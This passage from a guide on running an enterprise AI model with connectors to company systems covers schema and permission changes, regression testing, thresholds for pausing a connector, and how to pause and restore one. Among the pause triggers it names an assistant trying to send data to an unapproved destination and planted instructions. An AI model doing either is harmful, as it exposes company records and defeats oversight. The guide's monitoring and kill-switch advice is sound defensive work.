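| New schema (the tables and fields in a source system) | The ticket status "Open" becomes "Active", and a query finds no open tickets | Answers that use that system |
| New permission model | Access now depends on the queue instead of the user's role | Permissions, including withdrawal |
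| New tool, such as running code | Data has another way out | Permissions and planted instructions |

Schema changes are easy to miss because the query may still run without an error. Ahmed lists them among the unsolved problems and calls for a process that detects them before outdated descriptions reach the model. In the meantime, the administrator of each source system should have to notify the assistant's team before changing a field. Vendors may also alter a hosted assistant with little notice, so a few marker requests and questions with known answers should run automatically every day.

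Small differences in test scores between versions are often due to chance. Suppose the old model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 94, correcting seven of the old model's errors but making three new ones. If each of those ten changes were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 34% of the time. The three new errors deserve more attention than the four-point gain, especially if they all concern the same system.

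### When to pause a connector

The company should write down the reasons for pausing a connector before release, and name someone who can do it without calling a meeting. These reasons justify an immediate pause:

- A marker reaches an account that may not see it, whether in an answer or only in the model's input.
- Access still works after the longest delay the company has agreed to accept.
- The index has failed to update its permissions within that time.
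- The assistant tries to send data to an unapproved destination.
- The log stops, or no longer matches the source system's log.

One leaked marker is enough reason to act, because it proves that a route for leaks exists. Waiting for a second leak to estimate the rate would expose real records.

Some wrong answers are normal, so the company needs a threshold for investigating accuracy. If the assistant is usually right 90% of the time and staff check 50 random answers each week, they should expect about five errors. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 40, so ten is a reasonable point at which to investigate. If the errors all come from one system, the company can pause that connector and leave the others running.

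To pause a connector, an administrator should hide it from employees, revoke its tokens, remove its records from the index and any stored results, and stop scheduled reports that use it. While the ticketing connector is off, the assistant has to tell the analyst that it didn't check for tickets. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping a way to return to an earlier version that worked, which helps only when an update caused the fault.

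Before turning the connector back on, the team should find the cause, repeat the failed trial and others like it, and add the case to the permanent test set. If nobody can explain why a marker leaked, a clean retest isn't enough reason to resume.
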